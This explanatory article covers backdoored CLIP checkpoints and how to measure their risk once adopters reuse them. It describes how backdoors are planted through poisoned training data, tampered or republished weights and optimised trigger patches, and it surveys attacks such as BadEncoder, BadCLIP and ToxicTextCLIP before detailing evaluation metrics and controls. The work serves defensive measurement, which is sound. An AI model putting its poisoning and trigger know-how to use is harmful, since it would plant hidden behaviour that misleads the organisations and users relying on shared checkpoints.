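# Measuring the risk of a backdoored pretrained model after it is reused

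## What a backdoored pretrained model is and how attacks on it are scored

A pretrained model is a neural network that one party trains on a large, general dataset so that others can use it for their own tasks. These users download a checkpoint, which is a file containing the model's weights. The weights are numbers set during training that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A single checkpoint can end up in many unrelated systems. For example, a shop might use it to sort product photographs, while an archive uses the same file to search its pictures by typed description.

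A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Researchers have built backdoored versions of many pretrained models to study the danger, and they usually score each one on the task its designers had in mind. An organisation that adopts the model may use it for a quite different task, for which the published score can be too high or too low.

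People download pretrained models because training them is expensive. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) reports that one large image-and-text model took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors. Few adopters can repeat that training, and even fewer can inspect the training data, so they largely trust the file they download.

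### CLIP and its similarity score

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), an image-and-text model that OpenAI released in January 2021, has become the usual test case for backdoors in reusable models. It consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that turns a caption into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding. OpenAI trained the encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes the method. Each training step takes a batch of N image–caption pairs and compares every image with every caption, which gives N matching pairs and N(N − 1) mismatched ones. Training adjusts both encoders so that the embeddings of matching pairs become more similar and those of mismatched pairs become less similar.

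Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, write the resulting score for an image x and a text t as

$$s(x,t)=\gamma\,\frac{f_V(x)\cdot f_T(t)}{\lVert f_V(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(t)\rVert}$$

where $f_V$ is the image encoder and $f_T$ the text encoder. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. The factor γ is a single positive number that the model learns in training. It stretches the differences between cosines before the system turns them into probabilities, and it never changes which caption comes first. Other accounts, such as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), describe this scaling in terms of a learnable "temperature".

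This example uses invented embeddings with two entries each, whereas real ones have hundreds. A photograph of a dog has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), the caption "a photo of a dog" has (0.8, 0.6), and the caption "a photo of a cat" has (1, 0). All three have length 1, so the cosine between the photograph and a caption is the sum of the products of their matching entries, which is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 for the dog caption and 0.6 for the cat caption. With γ = 10, the scores are 9.6 and 6.0. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the total gives the dog caption a probability of about 97%.

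In zero-shot classification, CLIP classifies images without any labelled examples. The adopter writes a one-sentence caption for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose caption scores highest for the image. Retrieval uses the same score to rank a collection of images against a typed query.

Other systems use only part of the checkpoint. An adopter with some labelled pictures can keep only the image encoder, compute embeddings and train a small classifier on them. This is called a linear probe if the classifier is a single linear layer. The image generator Stable Diffusion instead runs CLIP's text encoder on the user's prompt, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) describes. Xiang and colleagues count three reusable outputs in one checkpoint: the image embedding, the text embedding and the score that combines them. A system's interface is which output it reads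 and what it decides from that output.

### Backdoors, triggers and the attack success rate

*CleanCLIP* (2023), a paper on defending CLIP-type models, traces backdoors in deep networks to an attack on ordinary image classifiers. The attacker added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to one chosen class, the target. A network trained on this data learns the normal task but also learns to associate the patch with the target.

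CLIP has no fixed list of labels, so a backdoor has to work through the embeddings. If the attacker's target is "cat" and a patch in the corner of the dog photograph moves the image's embedding from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.96, 0.28), the dog caption scores 9.36 and the cat caption 9.6, so the system reports a cat. An attacker could also work from the text side. If a rare word in the cat caption moved that caption's embedding to (0.6, 0.8), the caption would score the maximum of 10 against the unaltered dog photograph. Both backdoors do the same damage in a system that compares images with text. A system that reads only image embeddings takes no text, so only the patch would affect it.

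To score an attack on a classifier, researchers take N test images, add the trigger to each and count how many the model assigns to the target. The result is the attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,h(x_i\oplus\delta)=y^{*}\right]$$

Here h is the classifier, $x_i\oplus\delta$ is the i-th test image with the trigger added, $y^{*}$ is the target, and the bracket equals 1 when the equality holds and 0 otherwise. The second measure is clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants a high ASR without a noticeable drop in clean accuracy.

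Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, came very close to that. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten everyday classes, a classifier built on their clean encoder was right 76.14% of the time and one built on the backdoored encoder 76.18%. Nobody comparing the two on ordinary pictures would have noticed anything. (They call the second figure "backdoored accuracy"; later papers mostly say clean accuracy for both.)

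They also reported how often a clean model assigns the same triggered images to the target class, which many attack papers leave out. On STL10 the rate was 10.38%, about what one would expect with ten classes, since some of the test images really do belong to the target class. The rate can be much higher. When an untouched CLIP classified house-number digits zero-shot, it assigned 53.55% of the triggered images to the target digit. It was right on only 11.73% of clean images, so it was hardly recognising digits and evidently favoured one answer. The backdoor raised the rate to 100%, but the attack accounts for only about 46 percentage points of that.

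### How a backdoor gets into a published checkpoint

An attacker can tamper with the training data or with the finished weights. Poisoning means slipping false examples into the data and letting someone else train the model. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) studied CLIP-type models, which learn from images and captions scraped from the internet with no human review. It showed that poisoning 0.01% of the training data, or 300 pairs in a dataset of 3 million, was enough to plant a backdoor, whereas earlier attacks on labelled datasets needed to poison about 1% on average. The organisation that trains the model is unaware of the backdoor and publishes the model in good faith.

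An attacker who tampers with the weights needs to be in a different position. Jia and colleagues describe two who might be, a dishonest provider who plants a backdoor in its own model before release and a third party who alters a clean public model and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. Neither needs access to the adopter's data or training. In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues combine data poisoning with weight tampering. Their attacker continues training OpenAI's CLIP on a partly poisoned dataset and then publishes the infected model, though they note that the attacker could instead publish the dataset and let others train on it.

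An adopter who gets the file from its original publisher, and checks that it is the file the publisher released, is protected from a malicious republisher but not from poison in the data the original publisher scraped. *InverTune*, a defence paper by Sun, Li and colleagues from the NDSS security conference of February 2026, argues that the widespread release and reuse of open checkpoints increases the threat. In all of these scenarios the attacker's control ends at publication, and what the backdoor does afterwards depends on the adopter's choices.

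### Five attacks on CLIP

Five attacks recur in the research on reuse. They differ in where the trigger enters and in what the attacker ties it to.

BadEncoder uses a patch in the image as the trigger. Jia and colleagues alter a clean image encoder until it gives any picture with the patch nearly the same embedding as a reference image, such as a photograph of a truck from the internet. They leave the text encoder unchanged. They test the attack on small classifiers that they train on the embeddings and, for CLIP, on zero-shot classification as well.

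The poisoning attack of Carlini and Terzis, often called contrastive poisoning, also uses an image patch, but its false training pairs join patched images to captions about the target class. This gives the attacker less control than changing a label would, because training can accommodate a false pair by moving the image's embedding, the caption's, or both. Carlini and Terzis chose captions intended to change the image encoder. They scored zero-shot classification into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and also ran a linear probe.

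Two unrelated attacks share the name BadCLIP. In Liang and colleagues' version, the attacker first optimises the pattern of the patch so that patched images already lie close to descriptions of the target (bananas, in the experiments) and to real photographs of it. The weights then need only small changes, which makes the backdoor harder to detect and to remove by further training. The main test was zero-shot classification on ImageNet.

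The other version, from *BadCLIP* by Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023), leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It exploits prompt learning, which adapts CLIP with little compute by replacing hand-written wording such as "a photo of a" with learned numbers. The attacker supplies this adaptation, including a small extra network that computes a new prompt for each image. The trigger is faint noise across the picture. It shifts the image embedding directly and the text embeddings through the extra network, and together these shifts favour the target class. The attack needs the extra network to work well on classes absent from the attacker's training data. When Bai and colleagues instead used prompts that stay the same for every image, the ASR on those classes fell from 99.02% to 2.21%. They scored classification on 11 datasets and added a retrieval test with images as the queries.

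*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the five attacks with its trigger in the text. It poisons training captions so that appending a chosen word or sentence to any query brings up images of a target class, which was boats in the experiments. The paper scores text-to-image retrieval on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, by Hit@1, which is how often a target image comes first in the results. The paper also reports a 95.83% success rate for a poisoning attack that makes the model misclassify particular chosen images. That attack has no trigger, so its success rate is not a backdoor score, although the abstract gives the two figures side by side.

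| Attack | Model under attack | Original task | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder (Jia and colleagues) | Small image encoder | Trained classifier, STL10 | ASR 99.73% |
| BadEncoder (Jia and colleagues) | OpenAI's CLIP | Trained and zero-shot classifiers, STL10 | ASR 99.81% and 99.96% |
| Contrastive poisoning (Carlini and Terzis) | CLIP trained from scratch on 3 million pairs | Zero-shot classification, ImageNet classes | ASR about 50% |
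| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | OpenAI's CLIP, trained further | Zero-shot classification, ImageNet | ASR 98.81% |
| BadCLIP (Bai and colleagues) | Frozen CLIP with an added prompt network | Classification, mean of 11 datasets | ASR 99.52% |
| ToxicTextCLIP (Yao and colleagues) | CLIP trained from scratch on 1 million pairs | Text-to-image retrieval, COCO | Hit@1 92.66% (word), 98.68% (sentence) |

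The results in the last column are not comparable enough to rank the attacks. Carlini and Terzis's contrastive poisoning reached only 50%, but they poisoned one pair in ten thousand, while Liang and colleagues poisoned thirty times that share. BadEncoder's ASR dropped from 99.96% to 17.39% when Bai and colleagues reran it on CLIP and gave the attacker 1,000 additional images instead of the original 50,000. Hit@1 also counts a different event from ASR and has a different baseline. A clean model scored 0.38% Hit@1 on the ToxicTextCLIP test, while a clean model's ASR on STL10 was roughly 10%.

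These figures are now out of date as measures of what attackers can achieve on tasks they choose. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports near-perfect ASR with 0.3% of the data poisoned, across five model architectures and eleven datasets and against nineteen defences. Competent attacks now normally score high on the attacker's chosen task, so a high score does little to distinguish one dangerous checkpoint from another.

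### The attacker's task and the adopter's system

Each headline figure is a native score, meaning the attack's success on the task and protocol it was designed for. Evaluations have broadened somewhat. For example, Sun and colleagues score attacks on both ImageNet classification and COCO retrieval. But both tests use the same output, the combined image–text score, so they provide little evidence about a system that keeps only one of the encoders.

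A native score measures whether an attack works as designed, but an adopter needs to know what the attack will do in their own system. Its score there can be higher or lower. It is lower when the system does not use whatever the backdoor altered. Liang and colleagues found that one older attack scored 98.21% in zero-shot classification and 0.01% on a linear probe, using the same poisoned model.

An attack can also be stronger after reuse than its published score suggests. Some backdoors score near zero in the published file and become strong once the adopter adapts the model. In a less obvious case, BadEncoder tested three different truck photographs as the reference image, and with one of them the ASR was 0.23%. The paper's explanation is that the downstream classifier did not recognise that photograph as a truck. But a clean model scores 10.38% on the same test, so the patch must have been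 pulling even genuine trucks out of the truck class. The trigger was very probably working, but moving images into the wrong class. An adopter whose classifier did recognise the photograph could have faced a strong attack despite the published score of 0.23%.

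## How to specify and score one test of a reused model

An adopter who wants a figure for their own system must first decide what counts as a successful attack, which inputs to test, and what to compare the result with. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use attempts to bypass chatbots' safeguards to argue that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. They point out that a new medical treatment isn't shown to be better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Ranking a classifier's ASR against a search engine's Hit@1 is the same mistake with backdoor scores.

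DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation), which Xiang and colleagues published in June 2026, is a procedure for specifying such tests on CLIP checkpoints. Each test pairs one checkpoint with one interface, so a poisoned checkpoint gets a separate result for each way of using it. Xiang and colleagues deliberately do not combine these results into an overall score.

### What the evaluator fixes before measuring

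For each pair, the evaluator makes five choices before running anything.

- **The output read.** This is the image embedding, the text embedding or the image–text score.
- **The trigger's way in.** A patch needs a system that accepts images from outside, and a trigger word needs one that accepts text. Some attacks also need a particular mechanism, such as the added prompt network in Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP.
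- **The target event.** The evaluator translates the attacker's aim into something the system can do. "Aeroplane" is a label in a classifier, but in a search engine the event might be that a picture of an aeroplane comes first.
- **The test population.** These are the images, queries and candidate lists over which the evaluator averages.
- **The reference condition.** If the result is a change, the evaluator states what it is a change from, such as the same query without the trigger or the same query put to a clean model.

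The metric then follows from the target event. Xiang and colleagues write these choices up as "interface cards", one for each of seven interfaces.

| Interface | Output read | Trigger enters through | Target event | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | Image–text score | Image or prompt | Target class wins | Target success |
| Classification with a triggered caption | Image–text score | Caption or prompt mechanism | Triggered caption wins on images of the target | Query hijack rate |
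| Targeted retrieval | Image–text score | Query | Target item is returned | Hit rate, reciprocal rank |
| Image–text retrieval | Image–text score | Image or query | Target concept rises | Hit rate, reciprocal rank or "target exposure" |
| Text reranking | Image–text score | Query | Target rises in a fixed list | Change in hit rate or reciprocal rank |
| Classifier on frozen image features | Image embedding | Image | Classifier outputs the target | Target success |
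| Candidate selection | Image–text score | Query | Target candidate is picked | Top-1 selection, or its change |

The cards have two gaps. None covers a system that reads only text embeddings, as an image generator does, although Xiang and colleagues list this as one of the three classes of interface. The card for image–text retrieval allows three metrics and leaves the reference to the implementation. Xiang and colleagues report a value of 0.0001 for this interface, but the card does not specify which metric this is.

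### A complete card for a reranker

Many search systems work in two steps. A fast method fetches a short list of candidates, then a slower, more accurate model, called the reranker, puts the list in order. The reranker cannot add to the list, so an attacker who controls it can only promote a candidate that is already there.

Xiang and colleagues tested CLIP as a reranker on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The attacker wants searches for cars to return aeroplanes. The completed card follows.

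| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | One poisoned CLIP model, weights frozen |
| Output read | Image–text score, used to order the list |
| Trigger's way in | A trigger word placed before the user's query |
| Target event | The aeroplane candidate comes first |
| Population | 200 queries about cars, each with a fixed list of ten candidates: one aeroplane and nine distractors |
| Reference condition | The same query and the same list, without the trigger word |
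| Metric | Change in hit rate at 1 and in mean reciprocal rank |
| Not applicable if | The attack has no text trigger, or the system has no list to reorder |

Fixing the candidate lists in advance is the most important step, because otherwise the triggered query could also change which candidates reach the reranker. A rise in the aeroplane's position might then come from the first step of the search, and the evaluator could not attribute it to CLIP. Each list contains exactly one aeroplane, so the target event can always occur.

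The population field depends on some unstated judgement. Xiang and colleagues searched 20,000 caption records for words such as "car" and "vehicle" to find their queries, and for words such as "plane" and "jet" to find their targets. A photograph of an aeroplane whose caption doesn't mention one could therefore end up among the distractors. The effect is probably small, but an evaluator who labelled the pictures by eye would get slightly different lists and numbers. Xiang and colleagues also acknowledge that their archived results don't record which candidates they sampled, so nobody can rebuild the same 200 lists exactly.

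### Tests that do not apply

Before reporting a number, the evaluator checks that the interface reads the relevant output, the trigger can enter the system, the target event exists there, and any relative metric has a reference. If any of these conditions fails, Xiang and colleagues record the pair as not applicable (written "N.E.") and leave it out of all averages.

An evaluator cannot, for instance, give a trigger word as input to a classifier built on image embeddings. The evaluator could still run the classifier on photographs and count how often it output "aeroplane", but the count would not measure the trigger's effect.

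Writing zero in a not-applicable cell would understate the risk. BadEncoder, whose trigger is an image patch, has six cells in the main DIFE results. Three are not applicable, and the others are 0.9998, 0.9996 and 0.0001, so the attack succeeds through two of the three interfaces the evaluator could test. If the empty cells were filled with zeros, it would seem to succeed through two of six, and the mean would fall from 0.67 to 0.33. (The mean is a poor summary anyway, because the cells use different metrics.) Adding more tests that do not apply to the attack would lower the mean further, even though the model had not changed.

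Xiang and colleagues apply their own rule inconsistently. In their main results, they mark text reranking as not applicable for image-trigger attacks, but in their COCO table they report 0.000 for the same attacks on the same kind of task. These attacks define no triggered query, so the zeros probably come from comparing a query with itself and are better read as empty cells.

If a test does not apply because the trigger cannot reach the model, the adopter has some reassurance. The adopter can establish this by inspecting the system's inputs, without running the model, but it stops being true if someone adds an input that can carry the trigger, such as a search box. It also covers only the attack under test, since a model file with a known image trigger could also contain an undiscovered text trigger.

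A cell can also be empty because nobody ran the test, or because somebody ran it and lost the data. The evaluator should record these two cases separately from tests that cannot be posed, since more work could produce a score only in the first two cases.

### The common setup of the DIFE audit

Xiang and colleagues applied the cards to their reproductions of the five attacks described in the previous section, and later to a sixth attack of their own that alters the text encoder. All the checkpoints use the ViT-B/32 architecture, a fairly small version of CLIP that divides each image into squares 32 pixels wide. The software is OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation, and the starting weights are OpenAI's. The weights stay frozen during the audit. Only the interface, the trigger condition or the combination of encoders changes, so a difference between two cells in the same row cannot come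 from further training.

Most of the classification tests use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. The default target is "airplane". The more realistic searches use COCO, and for one of the selection tests a clean image generator produced the candidates in advance. Most results come from a single training run, but for the main classification scores Xiang and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and found a standard deviation of at most 0.0012.

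This design isolates the effect of the interface well, but it covers only one small architecture and ten classes, far fewer than most adopters have. The reproductions also start from OpenAI's finished weights, whereas the original models, from Carlini and Terzis and from ToxicTextCLIP, were trained from scratch.

The reproduced ToxicTextCLIP checkpoint looks much weaker than the original, though the two were tested on different data and their scores are not strictly comparable. Yao and colleagues reported that a target image ranked first for more than 90% of triggered queries. In the reproduction, a target ranked in the top five for only 7.5% of such queries, or 21.5% in the best of several variants. A low score for this checkpoint under another interface could therefore reflect the weak reproduction as much as the change of interface.

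### The metrics

For classifiers, the metric is **target success**, which is the ordinary ASR except that the target may differ from case to case. If the target is "aeroplane" in every case and a classifier gives that label to 7 of 10 patched photographs, target success is 0.7.

When the trigger is in a caption, the test runs the other way round. The evaluator takes unaltered pictures of the target and adds the trigger to the caption of some other class, the source. The **query hijack rate** is the share of the target pictures $X^{*}$ for which this triggered caption wins:

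$$\mathrm{QHR}=\frac{1}{|X^{*}|}\sum_{x\in X^{*}}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y^{\tau}(x)=y_s\right]$$

Here $y_s$ is the source class and $\hat y^{\tau}(x)$ is the class that CLIP predicts when the triggered caption is on the list. Suppose the evaluator gives CLIP four pictures of airplanes and adds the trigger to the car caption. If CLIP scores the car caption highest for three of them, the rate is 0.75. The correct caption, "a photo of an airplane", is still on the list, so the triggered caption must score higher than it.

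Search and reranking need metrics based on position. Let $r_i$ be the best rank that any target candidate reaches for query i, with 1 as the top. The **hit rate at K** is the share of queries for which a target appears in the first K places, and the **mean reciprocal rank** averages $1/r_i$:

$$\mathrm{H@}K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[r_i\le K\right],\qquad \mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

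If the best targets for four queries rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 10th, H@1 is 1/4, H@5 is 3/4, and MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.1)/4, or about 0.46. A hit rate changes only when a target crosses the cut-off, while MRR changes with every change of rank but gives most weight to the top few places. Moving from 2nd to 1st adds 0.5 to a query's score, while moving from 10th to 9th adds about 0.01.

A selector returns one candidate and discards the rest. With $\hat c_i$ for the candidate it picks from group i and $T_i$ for the targets in that group, **top-1 selection** is

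$$\mathrm{Sel@1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat c_i\in T_i\right]$$

A selector that picks a target in 2 of 5 groups scores 0.4. This score is calculated the same way as H@1, but the consequences differ because someone who receives a single selected picture has no other results to scroll to, as a search engine user would.

Finally, the **signed change** compares any of these metrics with its reference:

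$$\Delta m=m_{\text{attack}}-m_{\text{ref}}$$

If the trigger moves the four targets above to ranks 1, 1, 2 and 5, H@1 becomes 0.5 and MRR becomes 0.675, so ΔH@1 is +0.25 and ΔMRR is about +0.21. A negative change means the target moved down the ranking. Xiang and colleagues keep the sign and do not count a negative value as extra safety, since a trigger that demotes the target still changes the output. They call a cell "exposed" when its value is high and "weak" when it is small, but set no numerical boundary between them.

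### Chance levels and ceilings

All of these formulas can give a correct but misleading number. One reason is that the target event also happens without an attack. In the COCO retrieval test, 250 of the 5,000 candidates are targets, so random ordering would put a target first for 5% of queries and somewhere in the first five for about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). In a reranking list of ten with a single target, random ordering gives 10% for H@1, 50% for H@5 and 0.29 for MRR.

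Chance also explains two DIFE scores that look like partial successes. In zero-shot classification on CIFAR-10, ToxicTextCLIP scores 0.0971 and Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP scores 0.0973. Neither score is evidence of a backdoor, because a tenth of the test images are aeroplanes and the clean model assigns about 9.9% of images to that class. ToxicTextCLIP scores 0.0009 in the retrieval column of the same table. The attack shows no effect in either column, although a reader comparing the two might conclude that it is a hundred times stronger in classification.

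Random ordering is only a rough guide to what a clean model does. A good search model ranks aeroplanes far down the list when somebody searches for a car. With 250 targets among 5,000 candidates, the best-placed target would rank about 20th on average under random ordering. In an example from the COCO test, the best-placed target ranked 886th for a car query without the trigger. A trigger that raised it to 20th would have a large effect but would still leave H@1 and H@5 at zero for that query. The evaluator therefore needs a measured reference as well as the chance level.

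A high reference causes the opposite problem. On one reranking test, ToxicTextCLIP's target already came first for 98.5% of clean queries. The trigger lowered this to 96.0%, a recorded change of −0.025. The largest possible gain was 0.015, so the test could hardly have detected a successful attack. Xiang and colleagues' own text-encoder attack has +0.965 in the same column, the largest gain possible from its reference of 0.035. Listing the two results together makes them look comparable, although the second attack had over sixty times as much room to rise as the first.

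The choice of K can create a ceiling too. In one variant of the text-encoder attack, which changed only a few of the encoder's components, the trigger raised H@1 by 0.745 but H@5 by only 0.020. A target in first place is also in the top five, so H@5 must have been at least 0.745 with the trigger and therefore at least 0.725 without it. Because H@5 was already high, reporting it alone would have made the attack look weak.

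The remedy is to report the reference value beside the change and to choose queries for which the target's reference value is low. An evaluator can also divide the gain by the largest gain possible, $(m_{\text{attack}}-m_{\text{ref}})/(1-m_{\text{ref}})$, although this ratio becomes unstable when the denominator is as small as 0.015.

### Small samples

Suppose the reranker test on 200 queries produces no hits. The usual 95% confidence interval, the observed rate p plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is then zero plus or minus zero, which wrongly implies that the test proved the attack never works. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) documents this failure and recommends either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for yes/no outcomes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared a range of methods on small evaluations and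 also chose Wilson for yes/no results.

For zero hits there is a short calculation that anyone can check. If the true success rate is p, the probability of seeing no hit in n independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With n = 200 the result is 1.5%. An attack that succeeds once in 67 attempts would still produce no successes in 200 attempts in one evaluation out of twenty. The Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 1.9%, mainly because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end.

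Whether 1.5% matters depends on how often the attacker can try. An attacker who sends 100 different triggered queries, each with a 1.5% chance of success, has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the evaluator needs about 3,000 tests without a hit.

These intervals cover only the choice of queries or images, not variation between training runs, which can be much larger. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), a paper on backdoors that become active when the adopter retrains the model, tested one older attack on 35,072 medical images and found an ASR of 57.02%, plus or minus 9.18 points over five runs. With that many images, the sampling error in a single run is only about half a point. Almost all of the uncertainty therefore came from training, and testing more images would not have reduced it.

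### Separating the trigger's effect from drift

A poisoned checkpoint differs from the clean one in more than its response to the trigger, because further training also changes how the model responds to ordinary inputs. If the reference comes from a different model, the score can include this drift.

The DIFE selection tests have this problem. Their reference is the clean CLIP model with the clean query. In one test, the clean selector picked a target in 24.8% of groups, and the checkpoint backdoored with Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP picked one in 15.6%, a change of −9.2 percentage points. But that attack's trigger is an image patch, and the test contained no patch, so the whole change is drift. Xiang and colleagues explain that for such checkpoints the test measures only whether using the poisoned model as the selector promotes the target.

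The evaluator can separate drift from the backdoor by measuring the clean and the poisoned model, each with and without the trigger. Suppose the metric is the sum of a baseline a, a drift d that comes with the poisoned weights, an effect t that the trigger has on any model, and the backdoor effect b, which appears only when the trigger and the poisoned weights are both present. The figures in this table are invented, except for the drift, which is about the size just described.

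| | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | a = 0.25 | a + t = 0.27 |
| Poisoned model | a + d = 0.15 | a + d + t + b = 0.40 |

Comparing the poisoned model under the trigger with the clean model on a clean query gives 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, which is d + t + b. Comparing the poisoned model with itself, as DIFE's reranking test does, gives 0.25, or t + b. That removes the drift and leaves the trigger's ordinary effect. To remove both, the evaluator subtracts the trigger's effect on the clean model from its effect on the poisoned one:

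$$D=\left[m(P,\text{trigger})-m(P,\text{clean})\right]-\left[m(C,\text{trigger})-m(C,\text{clean})\right]=(t+b)-t=b$$

P is the poisoned model and C is the clean one. In the example, D is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23, so the simple comparison with the clean model would have missed about a third of the backdoor's effect. Statisticians call D a difference in differences.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a forerunner for language models. Their measure is the absolute difference between the poisoned and the clean model's ASR on the same triggered texts. It removes t but keeps d, and it loses the sign. Even so, it greatly reduced the apparent strength of an attack that uses writing style as its trigger, for example by rewriting a sentence as poetry. On film reviews, a poisoned BERT, a widely used language model, reached an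 ASR of 93.35%, but a clean BERT reached 79.45% on the same sentences, a gap of only 13.90 points. Some of the rewritten sentences no longer resembled the training data, and others had changed their meaning, so that the attacker's label was now correct. With a conventional inserted trigger, the poisoned model scored 100% and the clean model only 8.92%.

In some settings, the clean model's attack success rate (ASR) is zero, so there is no baseline to subtract. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) trained clean control models through the same stages as the poisoned ones and found that their ASR was 0.0% at every stage. The attack counted as successful only if the language model produced a particular payload, which a clean model would not be expected to produce by accident. A clean ten-way classifier can give the attacker's target answer by accident, because it always picks one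 of only ten answers.

That experiment also used the right kind of control, a clean twin that starts from the same weights as the backdoored model and goes through the same training on data without the poison. If the evaluator instead uses OpenAI's original CLIP as the clean model, b also includes any change in trigger sensitivity that ordinary further training would have caused. Researchers who build their own attacks can train a clean twin, but an adopter who has only the published file usually can't and has to use the original model, which gives a less certain answer.

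The double difference combines four measurements, so if each came from its own sample of queries, its margin of error would be twice that of a single rate. Using the same queries throughout and computing the difference query by query usually reduces that margin. The formula also assumes that the effects add up, which fails when a rate is near 1. If drift alone takes the target to 0.98, the trigger can add no more than 0.02, and D will be small however strong the backdoor is.

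Drift should have its own line in the results because it can itself be a harm. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) studied a poisoned CLIP text encoder inside the image generator Stable Diffusion. The attacker had tied a trigger to the style "black and white". Chen and Zhu ran prompts without the trigger through the clean and poisoned encoders, and measured drift as one minus the cosine between the two embeddings. On average, the embeddings of prompts that asked for related styles drifted 9.43 times as far as those of neutral prompts. A user who asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat could get one in colour. For a backdoor that targeted an object, a dog, the ratio was only 1.50. They argue that standard quality checks miss this drift because few of the test prompts are close to the target. The double difference would also miss it, because it subtracts this kind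 of change.

### Inputs that already go to the target

For classifiers there is a more direct correction, which works on individual inputs. The ordinary ASR counts every triggered input that ends up in the target class, including those that belong there. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) defines the rate over inputs from other classes only. That removes the genuine members of the target class but still counts inputs that the model would have misclassified as the target anyway. Jin and colleagues also report a stricter flip rate, which excludes both:

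$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{flip}}=\frac{\#\{i:\;y_i\ne y^{*},\;f(x_i)\ne y^{*},\;f(x_i+\delta)=y^{*}\}}{\#\{i:\;y_i\ne y^{*}\}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true class of input i, $y^{*}$ is the target class, $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction without the trigger, and $f(x_i+\delta)$ is its prediction with the trigger. An input counts only if the trigger changes the prediction to the target class.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 tissue samples, 50 healthy and 50 with a tumour, and the attacker's target is "no tumour". Without the trigger, the model misclassifies 8 of the tumour samples as healthy. With the trigger, it classifies 49 of the healthy samples and 10 of the tumour samples as healthy, including the same 8. The ordinary ASR is 59/100, or 59%. Over tumour samples alone, it is 10/50, or 20%. The flip rate, the only one of these figures that measures the trigger's effect, is 2/50, or 4%.

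Jin and colleagues found a real case very close to this one in Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, labelled "tumor" or "no tumor". They took "no tumor" as the target, since a missed tumour can delay treatment, and tested the models on a hospital whose images were not used in the retraining. Latent Backdoor, one of the attacks they reran for comparison, had an ordinary ASR of 57.02% on a standard image network but a flip rate of only 1.89%. Nearly all of its apparent success therefore came from images that the model would have called tumour-free anyway.

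The correction also changes how the attacks compare. By ordinary ASR, Latent Backdoor looked more than half as strong as Jin and colleagues' own attack, which scored 91.94%. By flip rate, their attack scored 71.81%, about 38 times Latent Backdoor's rate. The correction is smaller when there are more classes, because fewer inputs belong to the target class. On aerial photographs in 21 classes, Latent Backdoor's ordinary ASR was only 5.43%, close to the one in 21 expected by chance, and its flip rate was 0.14%.

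The flip rate counts changes in only one direction. In the example above, a disturbance that moved five tumour samples into "no tumour" and five others out of it would score 10%, although the total number of "no tumour" results would not change. Jin and colleagues therefore also report the net increase in one experiment. A model retrained on handwritten digits gave the target digit for 10.32% of clean images and 10.37% of triggered ones. The net increase and the flip rate were both 0.04%, so almost none of the ordinary ASR of about 10% was due to the attack.

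A trigger can also flip a clean model's prediction, so a flip alone does not prove that there is a backdoor. Some triggers are noise optimised to push images towards the target, and this noise can work on models that nobody has poisoned. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), the optimised noise succeeded on 75.52% of images with a clean classifier and 96.52% with a poisoned one of the same design. Many of the successes on the clean classifier were presumably real flips, and an evaluator who tested only the poisoned model would have attributed such flips to the backdoor. The evaluator can avoid this by reporting the flip rate for both the poisoned model and its clean twin.

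## Reusing the image encoder

Many adopters keep only CLIP's image encoder, freeze its published weights, and train a smaller model on its output. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes frozen reuse as typical for CLIP, both in search systems and inside larger image-text models. These systems usually accept images from outside, so an image containing the trigger can easily get in. The trigger's effect then depends on which of the encoder's outputs the system uses.

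### How the backdoor passes into a new classifier

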